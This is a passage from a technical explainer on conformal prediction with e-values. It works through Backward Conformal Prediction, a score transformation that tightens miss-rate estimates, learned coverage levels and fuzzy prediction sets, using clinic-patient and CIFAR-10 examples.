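With a constant limit on set size, the set contains the classifier's top labels, up to that limit. With two classes and a limit of one, the set is the classifier's own prediction, so the method adds only the miscoverage level.

Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Hoc Conformal Prediction for Reliable Wireless Communications*, give the level as a formula. If q is the score of the best label left out, then

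α̃ = (sum of the calibration scores + q) ÷ ((n+1) × q).

The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability, as in the breast cancer experiment. For the clinic's 19 patients, the levels for Ann and Bea are as follows.

| Patient | Smaller p-value | Level for one label, probability score | Level for one label, log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (94% benign) | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Bea (55% benign) | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

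These two scores always give the same ordinary conformal sets, but e-values depend on the size of the scores as well as their order. The probability score can't exceed 1, and the clinic's calibration scores average 0.23, so even a patient with a 99.99% probability would get a level above 0.23. The log score has no upper limit and gives confident predictions lower levels.

One objection is that the method gives Bea a single label although the evidence against the other label is weak. Her level of 0.43 shows that it is weak, and a doctor who sees this level can ask for another test. The doctor needs to see it because the leave-one-out estimate describes the average patient and is the same for Ann and Bea (0.23 in the clinic with the log score).

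### When the average level is too optimistic

Gauthier and colleagues state the guarantee of Backward Conformal Prediction as

coverage ≥ 1 − average α̃, up to a first-order Taylor approximation.

The exact inequality limits the average of the ratio of misses to level. The approximation replaces this with the average number of misses divided by the average level. This is accurate when the level hardly varies between inputs, but the method is designed to let the level vary.

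Sets can miss the true label more often than their average level, as an invented example with two labels shows. The classifier is right on 60% of inputs, where the true label scores 0 and the other label 20, and wrong on the remaining 40%, where the true label scores 1 and the other label 0. The average score of the true label is 0.4. If each set is limited to one label, the level is 0.4/20 = 2% for the first group and 0.4/1 = 40% for the second. The average level is then 17.2%, but the sets miss the true label on 40% of inputs.

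The exact inequality still holds, since 40% of inputs incur a penalty of 1/0.4 = 2.5 and the rest incur none, for an average of exactly 1. *Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (Koning and van Meer, 2026) describes the inequality as stronger than the statement that the miss rate is at most the average level, but this population satisfies the inequality and violates that statement. By itself, the inequality implies only that the miss rate is at most the square root of the average level. For an average level of 4%, that bound is 20%.

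In an appendix, Gauthier and colleagues derive a bound that does not use the approximation. For a large calibration set, the miss rate is at most about

√(average of α̃²) × √(average squared score) ÷ average score,

where the scores are those of true labels. In the invented population this comes to 0.253 × 1.58 = 40%, which is correct. The bound is never lower than the average level, and it can be much higher when a few true labels have very high scores.

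The leave-one-out estimate also has an error. Gauthier and colleagues prove that this error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if the examples are independent draws from one population and the scores stay between two positive bounds. When the size limit depends on the data, they also assume that small changes in the scores cause only small changes in the levels. For constant size limits they give an explicit safety margin, but it is too wide to use. With scores between 0.1 and 1, 5,000 calibration examples and 90% confidence, the margin is about 5.5, and any margin above 1 is uninformative for a probability. Bringing it below 1 takes about 150,000 examples.

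### Tests with fixed and adaptive limits

The evidence that the method works in practice therefore comes from experiments. Gauthier and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes, and a classifier with 91.1% accuracy. They limited prediction sets to one, two or three labels, used 100, 1,000 or 5,000 calibration examples, and repeated each combination 200 times. Measured coverage was always above one minus the average miscoverage level, and the leave-one-out estimate came closer to that average as the calibration set grew.

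They also tried adapting the limit to each image, based on how mixed the labels are among the 20 most similar calibration images. If nearly all of those are cats, for example, the limit is one label; if the labels are very mixed, it is three. Coverage was again above the estimate.

Liu, Zeng and Wei (2026), in *Improving Backward Conformal Prediction via Non-Conformity Score Transformation*, measured how far the estimated miss rate is from the real one. They used another classifier on CIFAR-10, 200 calibration examples and 500 runs. The last column of the table, calculated from their miss rates, shows the typical error from counting how often the sets miss among 200 calibration examples.

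| Size limit | Miss rate | Error of the original estimate | Error after Liu and colleagues' change | Error from counting misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1% | 2.4 points | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |
| 2 | 2.3% | 5.4 points | 0.7 points | 0.8 points |
| 3 | 1.5% | 5.6 points | 0.5 points | 0.7 points |
| Depends on the image | 4.3% | 4.0 points | 1.2 points | 1.1 points |
| Depends on the image and the calibration set | 5.2% | 3.6 points | 1.3 points | not valid in general |

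When sets were limited to two labels, the original method estimated a miss rate of nearly 8%, but the actual rate was 2.3%. A doctor who required 95% coverage would have rejected sets that had almost 98% coverage.

Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that a constant limit does not need e-values if the examples are independent draws. The user can count how often the true label is among the classifier's top labels in the calibration set and use standard formulas to get a confidence interval. In the clinic, the classifier was right for 16 of 19 patients, so counting gives a miss rate of 16%, while the leave-one-out estimate is 23%. Counting works equally well if the limit depends only on the new input. The e-value method is more useful when the limit also depends on the calibration data, or when the user wants a level for each input.

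### How much Markov's inequality gives away

The original estimates are too high mainly because Markov's inequality uses only the mean. It is exact when the e-value is always either 0 or 1/α. Values in between add to the mean without causing any misses, but the inequality bounds the miss rate as if the whole mean came from e-values of 1/α.

Liu and colleagues therefore change the scores so that each input has only two possible values. If w is the score of the best label outside the size limit, scores below w become 0 and the rest become w. The returned sets stay the same if the limit does not depend on the calibration data. Correctly classified calibration examples now add nothing to the sum, so the level falls.

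In the clinic, only the three misclassified patients still count. With the log score, Ann's level falls from 0.16 to 0.11 and Bea's from 0.43 to 0.26. Su and colleagues prove that the exact inequality still holds after this change and the new level is never higher than the old one, as long as the limit depends only on the input.

The change also makes the choice of score much less important. With a limit of two labels, the original estimate was off by 5 points with the log score and 14 with the probability score. With the cumulative score, it was 48 points too high, which made it useless. After the change, all three errors were below 1 point.

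A lower estimate is also more likely to be too low. Liu and colleagues warn that the approximation can fail when the size limit is strict, and one label is the strictest limit possible. For small limits, they recommend one of two corrections. The simpler one replaces w with 1, which makes the level nearly the same for every input. This makes the average more trustworthy but hides the difference between Ann and Bea. The other keeps the levels and estimates the average of α̃ times the true label's e-value. The miss rate never exceeds that average, which is exactly 40% in the invented population.

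Su and colleagues tested the exact inequality instead of the approximation. In one task, a classifier had to identify which of four radio subcarriers had interference. They calibrated on 1,000 examples, tested on 200 and repeated this 500 times. The average of misses divided by level stayed at or below one with both the original and the changed scores. When they replaced the level with the classifier's own estimate, which is the total probability it gave to the labels left out, the average was often above one because the classifier was overconfident. The classifier's estimates were about as accurate overall, so the advantage of e-values here was mainly that they did not understate the risk.

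In another task, a base station had to choose up to three of eight beam directions for each user. The original e-value method gave the least accurate levels of the methods tested because its levels were too high. The changed scores gave more accurate levels, but in most settings their average level was below the miss rate in too many runs to satisfy a guarantee that holds for most calibration sets, though neither version comes with such a guarantee.

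### One threshold for all inputs, chosen afterwards

Gauthier and colleagues describe a method by Sarkar and Kuchibhotla (2023) for users who want to choose one level after seeing the calibration results and use it for every new case. With high probability over calibration sets, the method's coverage guarantees hold at all levels simultaneously, so the user may pick any level. The method requires independent draws from one population, whereas the e-value inequality requires only exchangeability.

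The method puts a confidence band around the share of true labels that score below each possible threshold. A simple band, which Su and colleagues give as an example, has a margin of

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the acceptable probability that the band is wrong somewhere. With 1,000 calibration examples and δ = 0.10, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. If a user likes the sets at some threshold and 5% of the calibration examples miss there, the user can report a miss rate of at most 8.9%. With the clinic's 19 patients the margin would be 28 points.

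In the beam task, Su and colleagues chose the threshold to meet a budget for the average number of directions, so difficult users could get more and easy ones fewer. They used a narrower band than this one. The average set size matched the budget, and the reported miss rate was high enough in at least 90% of runs, as intended.

This guarantee does not cover an analyst who raises α separately for each patient. In the pure-noise example with unlimited calibration data, the band has no width and every level is exactly right for the whole population, but the reports are still wrong because the analyst uses a different level for each patient. If the analyst instead chooses one threshold for everyone, some patients still get both labels or none.

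### Learning when a single label is worth it

A strict limit of one label forces a choice on every input. In *Adaptive Coverage Policies*, Gauthier and colleagues instead train a small neural network to choose the level. It sees the sum of the calibration scores and the scores of all candidate labels for the new input, and it learns to minimise

average number of labels + λ × average level.

A larger λ penalizes high levels more, which leads to larger sets. The training examples come from the calibration set, with each example treated in turn as the new input. The exact inequality still holds when the calibration data are used twice, because it allows the level to depend on all the data. Cherian and colleagues (2024) also fit a function that chooses the level, but they train it on separate data.

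With two classes, a set with both labels has size 2 and can have a level close to 0, because it always contains the true label. A single label has size 1 and level α̃, so it is better if λ × α̃ is below 1. With λ = 4, the first iris gets one label, at a total of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8. The second gets both, because a single label would bring the total to 3. Inputs with the weakest evidence therefore get two-label sets again instead of a forced choice.

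Gauthier and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 100 calibration images. They compared it with two methods that fix the level for every image at the average level the network had chosen. The table shows the average number of labels over five calibration sets, with 100 test images for each.

| Method | λ = 5 | λ = 10 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-values, learned level | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.63 |
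| E-values, fixed level | 1.26 | 1.33 | 1.92 |
| Ordinary conformal sets, fixed level | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.18 |

Learning the level made the e-value sets smaller, but the ordinary sets were smaller still, partly because the e-value guarantee relies on Markov's inequality, which is conservative. Coverage also differs at the same stated level, because e-value sets tend to contain the true label more often than guaranteed. The ordinary sets averaged 0.96 labels, so at least 4% of them were empty.

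The user can also aim for an average set size by adjusting λ and retraining. In a search for an average of two labels, λ was set to 40, 80, 60, 70 and then 65, and the final network gave 2.07 labels per test image. The supporting theorem covers only a constant level, so the evidence that this works for a trained network is experimental. Gauthier and colleagues accept that ordinary conformal sets may be preferable when a user has earlier calibration sets and predictions, because the user can then work out a good fixed level in advance.

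### Reporting the evidence for each label

Koning and van Meer go one step further and do not choose a set at all. Their fuzzy prediction set reports an e-value for every label, and each label is excluded at its own level, 1/e. With the log score, the clinic's patients get:

| Patient | E-value against benign | E-value against malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.2 | 6.3 |
| Bea | 1.8 | 2.3 |

For Ann, there is some evidence against "malignant", enough to exclude it at a level of 0.16, and none against "benign". For Bea, there is a little evidence against both labels, in nearly equal amounts. This resembles the confidence and credibility described earlier, but a reader may choose the level after seeing the e-values. The e-value of the true label is guaranteed to average at most one. This guarantee, like the inequality that follows from it, holds only on average and not for Bea in particular.

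An ordinary prediction set is the special case in which every e-value is either 0 or 1/α. At α = 0.10, excluded labels have an e-value of 10, so changing the level afterwards isn't useful. Lowering it makes the set include every label, because no e-value is large enough to exclude one, while raising it leaves the set the same but weakens the guarantee.

E-values are also easy to combine, because an average of e-values is an e-value even if they come from the same data. Suppose a clinic splits its data three ways and computes an ordinary set for Ann from each split at α = 0.10. Two of the sets exclude "malignant" and one includes it. The average e-value is (10 + 10 + 0)/3 = 6.7, which excludes "malignant" at a level of 0.15.

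Koning and van Meer let the user specify how valuable different amounts of evidence are, and derive the best e-value for that preference. If evidence up to 1/α is valued in proportion to its amount and evidence beyond that has no added value, the result is almost an ordinary prediction set, because nearly every label gets an e-value of 0 or 1/α. Most work on e-values instead maximises the average logarithm of the e-value, which suits evidence that accumulates over many rounds. Koning and van Meer point out that conformal prediction usually has only one round, so the logarithm is not always the right choice.

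A user who needs a definite set at a fixed level can draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and exclude every label whose e-value is at least u/α. At α = 0.10, this excludes "malignant" for Ann with probability 63% and for Bea with probability 23%. Coverage is at least 90% when averaged over the random draw as well as the data, but two patients with identical measurements could get different sets. Koning and van Meer advise against this unless a definite set is necessary.
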